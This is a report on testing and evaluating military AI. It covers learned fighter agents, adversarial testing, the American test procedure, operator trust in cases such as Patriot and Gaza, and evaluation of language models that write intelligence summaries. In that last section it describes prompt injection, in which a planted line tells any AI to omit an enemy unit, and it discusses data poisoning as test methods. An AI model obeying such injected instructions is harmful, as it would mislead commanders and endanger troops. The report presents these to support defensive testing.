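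A safety system of this kind greatly reduces the testing needed to show that a learned autopilot will not fly into the ground. It does little to reduce testing for a target recogniser, because no formula can specify what an ambulance looks like. The monitor also depends on its own sensors, so an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals may move the aircraft out of its permitted area without triggering the limit. If the system keeps interrupting the learned controller, the aircraft may be safe but unable to carry out its mission.

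### Learned agents in a real fighter

The United States has also used the F-16 in those tests, the X-62A, to test learned agents in air combat. It has two seats, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California under the Air Combat Evolution programme.

Agents had to go through software simulation and then simulation with real hardware before they flew. In December 2022, four developers (three companies and a university laboratory) put their agents in control of the aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the teams had no major problems but found some differences between the flight and simulation results.

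By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. That month it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently of its software but did not have to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Defense News (2024) adds that the two people in the cockpit also switched between agents to compare them.

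Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or about 5,000 per flight. They could also swap one agent for another in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some changes came from pilots' advice. Shield AI, one of the participating companies, describes in *Autonomy for the World* how pilots suggested a rule for controlling how fast the aircraft closes on an opponent at a given distance. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

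The flights established that learned agents can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft while people supervise, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had succeeded with the same software, they would show only that reliability was at least about 87% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software changed throughout, so even that figure is too generous. A member of the test team told The Air Current that every flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. This reflects well on the precautions, but it does not show how safe an agent would be without them.

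The flights also did not show publicly that the agents fight better than people. When DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) appeared, the Pentagon had not disclosed who won. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". The structure matters because, as Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the agents did not have to find their opponent with sensors. They received its position and movement directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits of data per second. Search, a military test pilot, adds that the X-62A had not faced jamming or an opponent who refused to cooperate with the test.

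In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin studied the step from simulation to flight more closely in a project called Have Remy. They trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had learned to handle. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six live flights. The missile was simulated in these flights, and the crew took back control when the agent had dodged it, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

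The agents mostly flew as expected, participants told Aerospace America, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. This maneuver might be a clever evasion or a habit that would injure a crew, and a tester who recorded only whether the missile missed could not tell which. The participants agreed that their method had carried the agents from simulation to flight, but they were not trying to measure how often an agent survives. According to The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed Martin says its engineers developed and tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. That speed is useful in an experiment with a crew on board, but hours of testing could hardly support a high reliability figure for each new version.

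Tests in April 2026 partly closed the gap that Search described. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target. The aircraft made 27 such intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. If no attempt failed, the 27 intercepts would support a reliability of about 89% for targets that behaved like those in the test.

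### Testing against hostile interference

An enemy can try to deceive a system's sensors, corrupt its training data or cut the signals it depends on. Testers examine each kind of attack separately before combining them.

To see how well a system resists deception, testers first measure its performance on ordinary scenes, then add camouflage, decoys or altered images and measure the drop. They also check whether the system's confidence falls along with its performance, since lower confidence would give the operator some warning.

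Corrupted training data, or data poisoning, is harder to test for because a poisoned model can behave normally in almost every case. Testers trace where the data came from and look for labels and images that do not fit the rest. They can also plant known bad examples in a copy of the data to see whether the developer's screening finds them. If it catches 45 of 50, the team has a rough measure of how well the screening works against that kind of corruption, though a capable enemy would design examples to look ordinary.

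Jamming tests usually take place on a controlled range, where testers weaken a radio link or navigation signal in steps. They record when performance starts to fall, whether the system detects the interference and what it does next. A drone that abandons its task and returns home when it loses its link has behaved more safely than one that drifts on while treating a wrong position estimate as accurate, even if the second drone happens to finish the mission.

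Passing tests against known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand new ones. Suppose 1% of all feasible disguises defeat it. By the reliability formula, a tester who tries 299 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, but so does an enemy who does the same. Even one weakness that the tester fails to find and repair is enough for the enemy, who can use it in every later attack. A detector that resists 99% of disguises in testing could therefore miss almost every drone in a well-prepared raid.

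Known attacks are the ones that researchers have published or units have met, so they are not a random sample of possible attacks, and developers may have trained the system to resist exactly those. A test is more informative if an independent team has detailed knowledge of the system and time to invent attacks that the developers have not seen. The team then reports whether it succeeded and how much time and access it needed. If the team fails, that shows only that it could not break the system in the time allowed.

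### The American operational-test procedure

The Department of Defense turns many of these methods into duties in Manual 5000.101. The procedure has the following steps:

1. In planning, testers assess the risks to the mission and decide how much testing they justify. The test strategy has to cover simulation, system safety, teamwork between people and machines, and monitoring for later changes that call for new tests. The detailed plan states when and how often developers retrain the model, including during test events, and which tests must follow.
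2. In preparation, testers hold a readiness review and repeat it if the programme changes significantly.
3. Testers may examine the model by itself, but they must examine it inside the complete system, with its users and on the hardware planned for service. They also assess the consequences of possible errors.
4. During the trials, testers automate as much as they can, record unexpected outcomes and gather evidence on how the system senses its surroundings, processes the data and performs its tasks. They must justify their conclusions across the full range of operational conditions.
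5. Analysis and reporting follow the department's general rules for operational tests.
6. After fielding, test organisations support monitoring, help detect changes in the incoming data and support the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

When testers examine whether a system survives attack, they must also cover hostile techniques such as data poisoning and evasion. The department also recommends several newer methods. In differential testing, testers give the same inputs to similar systems and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. In fuzz testing, they feed a system random and unexpected inputs to find weaknesses.

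The manual sets no number of trials, confidence level or minimum reliability, so testers have to define for themselves what makes a test adequate. This is reasonable, since a maintenance predictor needs less evidence than a loitering munition, but it lets a programme short of time choose a standard that it knows it can meet. The duty to cover the full range of conditions is also hard to carry out, as the 1,794 trials for six conditions suggest. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, the usual way to train air-combat agents, so it gives no procedure for the kind of learning that most needs live trials.

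### Late testers and a smaller test office

Testers can influence the number of trials, the simulator and access to the supplier's data only if they join a programme before officials sign the contract. GAO examined eight American weapon programmes and found that officials in nearly half had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the weapon. Some programmes formed their test teams only after finishing the strategy. Air Force testers said that in some cases getting models and data from the contractor had then taken an extra year of negotiations. Navy testers said the system gives programme managers little reason to contact them early.

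The programmes were not chosen for their use of AI, but involving testers late is probably worse for learned systems, because access to training data and control over model updates depend on the contract. GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025, among them to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development and get regular feedback from users. The department accepted seven fully and five partly, and rejected one. According to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department had not yet addressed any of them.

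In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, to shed redundant work and reduce its staff. He expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the office's redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The cut did not stop testing, because the military services carry out the trials themselves. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

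Published figures for the size of the cut differ. Defense One gives a starting point of 94 employees, and the letter from Warren's office gives 126 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) has the most detailed count. Its table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office regained some posts but still had about half its earlier number. Some groups recovered more than others, with air warfare going from 14 posts to 4 and then 6, and cyber assessments from 10 to 5 and back to 9.

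The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides staffing. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cut and nearly four in January 2026. This ratio does not account for the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less secure space for classified work.

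The cuts clearly reduced the office's capacity, but it is less certain whether they have put faulty weapons into service. Staff told GAO that the risk of undocumented shortcomings had grown, which is an informed judgement rather than a count of faults. The risk is probably highest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, yet by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. Staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

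A second office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Checking test results has also become harder for outsiders. By the end of July, DOT&E had taken all its public annual reports off its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

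## Testing whether operators rely on a system when they should

A detector can pass every trial and still contribute to a bad decision, because its operators may believe it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air defence batteries made the opposite error, trusting their computers too much and shooting down two friendly aircraft that the computers had classified as missiles.

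A force therefore needs calibrated trust rather than simply more trust. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) note in *Trust in AI* that the wrong level of trust can lead people to misuse a technology or leave it unused. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

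### Two rates that a test should report

Stated trust is how much operators say they trust a system in a questionnaire, observed reliance is how often they follow it, and reliability is how often it is right. Testers sometimes measure only stated trust. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, warns against this in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know".

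Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Operators accept 882 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

The operators approved 96% of the recommendations, which sounds like a sign of a good system and a satisfied crew. But they stopped only one error in five. A test should report two rates that show this:

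- The acceptance rate for right recommendations, *a*, is 882/900, or 98%.
- The rejection rate for wrong recommendations, *r*, is 20/100, or 20%.

Suppose a share *q* of a system's recommendations are right, and operators approve a share *a* of the right ones and reject a share *r* of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). If *q* is 90% and *a* is 98%, the approval rate is about 98% when operators catch no errors and about 88% when they catch every one. Most approvals are of correct recommendations, so the approval rate is a poor measure of *r*.

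The two rates also show whether human review helps. If each decision is a yes or no, the operators make 80 + 18 = 98 mistakes, compared with 100 if they had accepted everything. Review reduces mistakes only when (1 − *q*)*r* > *q*(1 − *a*). If an upgrade raised the system's accuracy to 95% and the operators behaved as before, they would prevent 10 mistakes and add 19 in 1,000 decisions, so the system would make fewer mistakes without them. But the mistakes may not be equally serious. A force may accept many missed targets to avoid one attack on its own aircraft, which is a good reason to report both rates instead of a single total.

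A low *r* indicates automation bias only if the operators had information that could have exposed the error. If they had none, accepting the recommendation was reasonable, and the remedy is a better sensor or display. Testers should therefore mark in advance which errors an attentive operator could catch.

They also need enough system errors to estimate *r*. If operators catch 20 out of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for *r* is roughly 13% to 29%. A system that is right 99% of the time would make only about ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, too few for a useful estimate. Yet accurate systems may need this test most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

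### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how roughly 9,000 adults responded to advice in a simple military task. The participants came from Sweden, the UK, France, Russia, the US, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

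After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The participant gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then change the answer, and the main measure was how often people switched. Recording a first answer let the researchers distinguish people who followed the advice from people who would have agreed with it anyway.

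When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by a little under two percentage points.

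However, the curve combines switches from right to wrong with switches from wrong to right, so it does not measure automation bias alone. A person who drops a wrong answer after good advice has relied on the system correctly. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The experiment supports the claim that people with different backgrounds use the same advice differently, but it is weaker evidence that a little knowledge makes them rely on it too much.

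### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

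The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials where this mistake was impossible because the advice was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. *r*, as used in the earlier example, was about 92% for cadets and 82% for the public.

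Stated trust in AI would not have predicted this gap, since it averaged 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public on a scale from 0 to 1. The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about testing. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public switched about equally often either way. In the experiment, the two advisers were wrong equally often. Relying more on a system described as well tested is sensible if the description is honest, but it would also make cadets vulnerable to a supplier who exaggerates.

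The study reports similar rates of algorithm aversion for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), but these are hard to interpret because they too are shares of all trials, and the advice was right in about half of them. Read literally, they would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, most cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to change it, since they averaged 77% in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides useful evidence about *r* but little about *a*.

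The study also doesn't establish why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest military education and exposure to AI as reasons, but in their statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The public's practice scores averaged 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have more reason to defer to an adviser. The model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every difference between volunteers at one American academy in 2025 and young people from nine countries in 2022.

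### How far survey experiments carry over to combat

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited applicability to the real world. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. A survey does not reproduce the conditions that a Patriot commander described in his crews' work, "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

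The advice in the survey was also wrong about half the time, which may have kept participants alert. A fielded system would normally be right far more often, so its operators might catch a smaller share of its errors than the cadets did. The participants worked alone, without a superior pressing them to fire. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a detector misses a drone.

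Survey experiments are still useful for comparing two displays or two descriptions of a system, because researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to see one or the other. A force can use the results to choose what to try next with real crews, but it should not use the 8.3% as an estimate of how often a trained unit will accept a wrong target.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system classified objects by programmed rules, not machine learning, but its crews, like the users of a learned system, had to judge when to rely on it. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

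The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many contributing causes. The classification rules covered missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification system did not reply to the battery, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had poor information about the airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, although Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

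Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would then fire by itself. The battery fired, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

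The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with eight successes and one probable success against the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and up to 60 Patriot units could observe them, so even a very small chance of misclassifying an aircraft made an accident likely. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and that operators needed more control.

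Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This figure leaves out any false classifications that the crews rejected, so it is not their error rate. Earlier operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, according to Hawley, but the crews' training did not cover it. The army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes and never tested the assumption.

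During a 2006 test of revised software, mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, and the crews had not met their training objectives. In 1992, Hawley had warned the army against relying on automatic mode, so he has a stake in the argument, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training.

### Machine-generated targets in Gaza

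The evidence from Gaza is much weaker because outsiders have seen neither the systems nor records of how analysts used them. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two of the Israeli military's tools. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates lists of buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, reported that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. One unnamed source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The article also reported that the army knew the Lavender system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. +972 also shared its account with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

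If the account is accurate, the check was badly suited to the likely errors. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the system has picked out a woman, but it can't distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. For male civilians misidentified as fighters, *r* would be close to zero, however carefully the analyst performed the check.

The Israeli military says the claim that its tools select targets autonomously is "completely false". In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.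 In an earlier statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's description of a rating.

The two accounts differ partly because the military describes its rules, while Abraham's sources describe how people worked during the first weeks of the war. The rules require independent examination but don't show how long analysts spent on it, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one source and may not be typical. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation, and attribute the results to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were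 going wrong, the cause was bad human rules and not malfunctioning machines.

The remedy for brief checks of a system's recommendations depends on their cause. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue as possible causes. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would do little if commanders had told analysts to accept the machine's suggestions. An investigator would need the time spent on each recommendation, the number rejected, the instructions in force and later evidence of who the targets were.

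### Remedies for misplaced reliance

**Planted errors** let trainers both show crews how a system fails and measure *r*. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board called for training with "unbriefed surprises". About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate *r* to within ten percentage points if the trials are independent. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, since obvious ones would lead trainers to overestimate *r*. Trainers must also include unusual recommendations that are right. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, training that raised *r* from 20% to 60% but lowered *a* from 98% to 90% would increase total mistakes from 98 to 130, because operators would reject 90 right recommendations instead of 18.

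The army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley also says that the army has not made the training much longer. A crew that has seen a few staged failures may recognise those but still miss a new one.

If a system displays its uncertainty, operators have a reason to check some recommendations more closely than others. The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that trained users can take such information into account, although they saw a general label rather than a score for each target. A score also has to be calibrated for the conditions of use, such as those in Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

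**Explanations** have mixed effects. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "matched on speed and descent" would help a Patriot crew mainly if it led them to check what else flies with that speed and descent. Swedish researchers have also run experiments on explanations.

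Time to review would probably have saved the Tornado, because new information was about to arrive. It helps much less if the operator will have only the same image and score a minute later. A crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time to review, so it has to decide beforehand when to allow automatic fire.

Faster systems can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Before 2026, an American corps used about 20 people to run targeting with the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that commanders got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved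 to spend longer checking recommendations or to carry out more strikes. Neither comparison measures how often staff caught a wrong recommendation.

**Authority to refuse** has to be usable in practice. After the F/A-18 incident, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement, although the army had taught its crews to fire early and trust the system. An operator who expects trouble for missing a real missile will seldom refuse. Commanders can also give the decision to someone else, as the US Air Force did when it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. That prevented further mistakes, but Hawley says it in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Testers can measure the effect of pressure from above by having a superior press for a quick decision in some trials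 and comparing both rates with those from the other trials.

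## Testing language models for planning and intelligence work

Testers can count how often operators reject wrong recommendations only if they know which recommendations were wrong. This is fairly easy to determine when a system identifies an aircraft type. It is hard when the system drafts a plan or an intelligence summary, because a single error, such as a reference to a bridge that does not exist, can appear in text that is otherwise clear, well organised and correct.

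Military headquarters already use language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Gemini.

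### What differs from testing a detector

A good summary or plan can take many forms, so experts have to grade a model's answers. This is slow and limits the number of tasks a test can include.

The same question can also produce a different answer each time. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score *z* and then picks one at random. The probability of picking fragment *i* is

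*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A low setting of the temperature, *T*, makes the model almost certain to choose the highest-scoring fragment, and a high setting makes the fragments' chances more equal. One different fragment early on can greatly change the rest of the text. Lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more repeatable, but it also makes its mistakes more repeatable.

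Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how much the answers of eight models varied when the same prompt was repeated. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises in which the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. All five answers agreed on 43% of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the crisis prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers set the temperature to 1 and shuffled the options before every run, so a system with a lower temperature and a fixed option order would probably vary less.

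Sentences in the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. An officer who describes a situation more dramatically than a colleague may therefore get different advice. Jensen and colleagues used only English, but they cite a finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. A force should therefore run its tests in the language its staff use.

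Facts invented by a language model are harder to notice than a detector's false alarms. An operator can check a detection by looking at the marked part of the image. But a false sentence in a summary may cite a real report that doesn't contain the claim, and an officer has to open the report to discover the error.

Changing the model can alter all of this at once. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Instructions that staff had refined for Claude may work differently with another company's model.

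### Testing a model that writes intelligence summaries

Suppose a division's intelligence section wants a model to turn about 40 incoming reports into a two-page summary for the commander every morning.

The test tasks should come from the section's own work, such as bundles of reports from past exercises, and testers should not show them to the supplier. Some should come from quiet days, when the right summary is that little has changed, because a model may make such days sound eventful. The graders should agree on what counts as a serious error before anyone sees a result. A reasonable definition is a false statement or an omission that could lead the commander to attack the wrong place or leave troops unprotected.

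Experienced intelligence officers then grade the summaries without knowing who wrote them. All the texts first need to be in the same format, since the layout can reveal that a model wrote one. At least two officers should grade each summary, because experts differ in how they interpret free text. In a side experiment, two of Jensen's colleagues independently compared 40 free-form recommendations with the options in the main test. At least one of them matched the recommendation to the model's usual choice in 28 cases, but both did so in only 20.

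Testers should have the model write every summary several times, with the request worded in different ways. If it makes a serious error in one run out of ten on a given task, testers will miss the problem 90% of the time with a single run and 59% of the time with five. However, summaries of the same reports are not independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, 100 tasks repeated five times provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, using the same correction as for drones flown on the same day.

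Some bundles should contain false documents. For example, testers might include a forged report that a bridge is down, along with two reports that contradict it, and count how often summaries repeat the claim without a warning. Another document might contain a line telling any AI system to leave out a certain enemy unit. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and its source material as the same kind of text. The testers also need surprising reports that are true, because otherwise a model that ignored everything unusual would score well.

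Officers without the model do the same tasks in the same time, and a third group does them with the model's help. The third group is necessary because even a good model may not improve the officers' work. They may approve a fluent draft out of automation bias, or spend longer checking it than they would have spent writing it. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that early results of AI in the US services have in some cases fallen short of the hype. A force cannot tell whether its own system is one of those cases unless it has measured how its staff perform without it.

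After every update, the testers test the model again on a reference set of old tasks and some new ones. Running the tasks takes minutes but grading takes days, so officers can first grade the bundles that contain false documents and those on which earlier versions failed.

### Average quality and serious errors

In this example, with invented figures, graders score 100 summaries from each source on a scale from 0 to 10. Every summary with a serious error gets a 3.

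| | Average mark of sound summaries | Summaries with a serious error | Average mark of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 7.0 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Model | 8.5 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Updated model | 9.0 | 10 | 8.4 |

The updated model has the highest average mark and the staff the lowest, but the updated model also made the largest number of serious errors and the staff the smallest. Serious errors rose by four after the update, yet the average still went up because the ordinary summaries improved. A supplier who reported only the average could truthfully call the update the best version so far.

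If *e* is the share of summaries with a serious error, the chance of at least one such summary in *n* mornings is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, assuming errors on different mornings are independent. Over 20 mornings, the chance is 33% for the staff, 71% for the model and 88% for the updated model. If officers edited the first model's drafts, they would have to catch more than two thirds of its serious errors to do better than staff working alone. The better writing might be worth the errors in background reading, but it would not be in a summary that commanders use to choose targets.

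A hundred summaries are usually enough to compare averages this far apart, but not error rates. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rates overlap, running from about 0.2% to 7% for the staff and from about 2% to 13% for the first model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 6%, testers would need nearly 400 summaries from each. They can find weaknesses faster by using more bundles with false documents, as long as they report those results separately, because the error rate on such bundles differs from the rate on an ordinary morning.

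### The Pentagon's search for a common test system

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a system that could run tests like these on any supplier's model. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is its partner in the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), which quotes the solicitation, the government wants benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. It also wants an "evaluation harness", which is software that connects to a model, gives it the tasks and scores the results.

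The harness has to support three kinds of test that an ordinary benchmark leaves out:

- **Teams.** Experts must be able to compare workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Defense News' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the aim of finding out whether teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".
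- **Degraded networks.** The harness must simulate stress and failing connections in a repeatable way. For the intelligence section, testers could deliver only half the reports and see whether the summary mentions the gap.
- **Deliberate attack.** The harness must automatically try hostile prompts and known patterns of attack.

*DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) describes a solicitation for benchmarks that must resist gaming, distinguish between levels of performance, and include baselines from open models. Companies were left to propose how to develop the scoring criteria, so how the benchmarks treat rare but serious errors will depend on the winning proposal.

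Companies had until 24 March to respond. DIU's *Work With Us* page gives 60 to 90 days as a common time to award a contract. On that schedule, an award would have come by late June. By early December the unit no longer listed the solicitation as open, and it does not seem to have announced an award. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) had already described a similar prototype for the department that covered language models.

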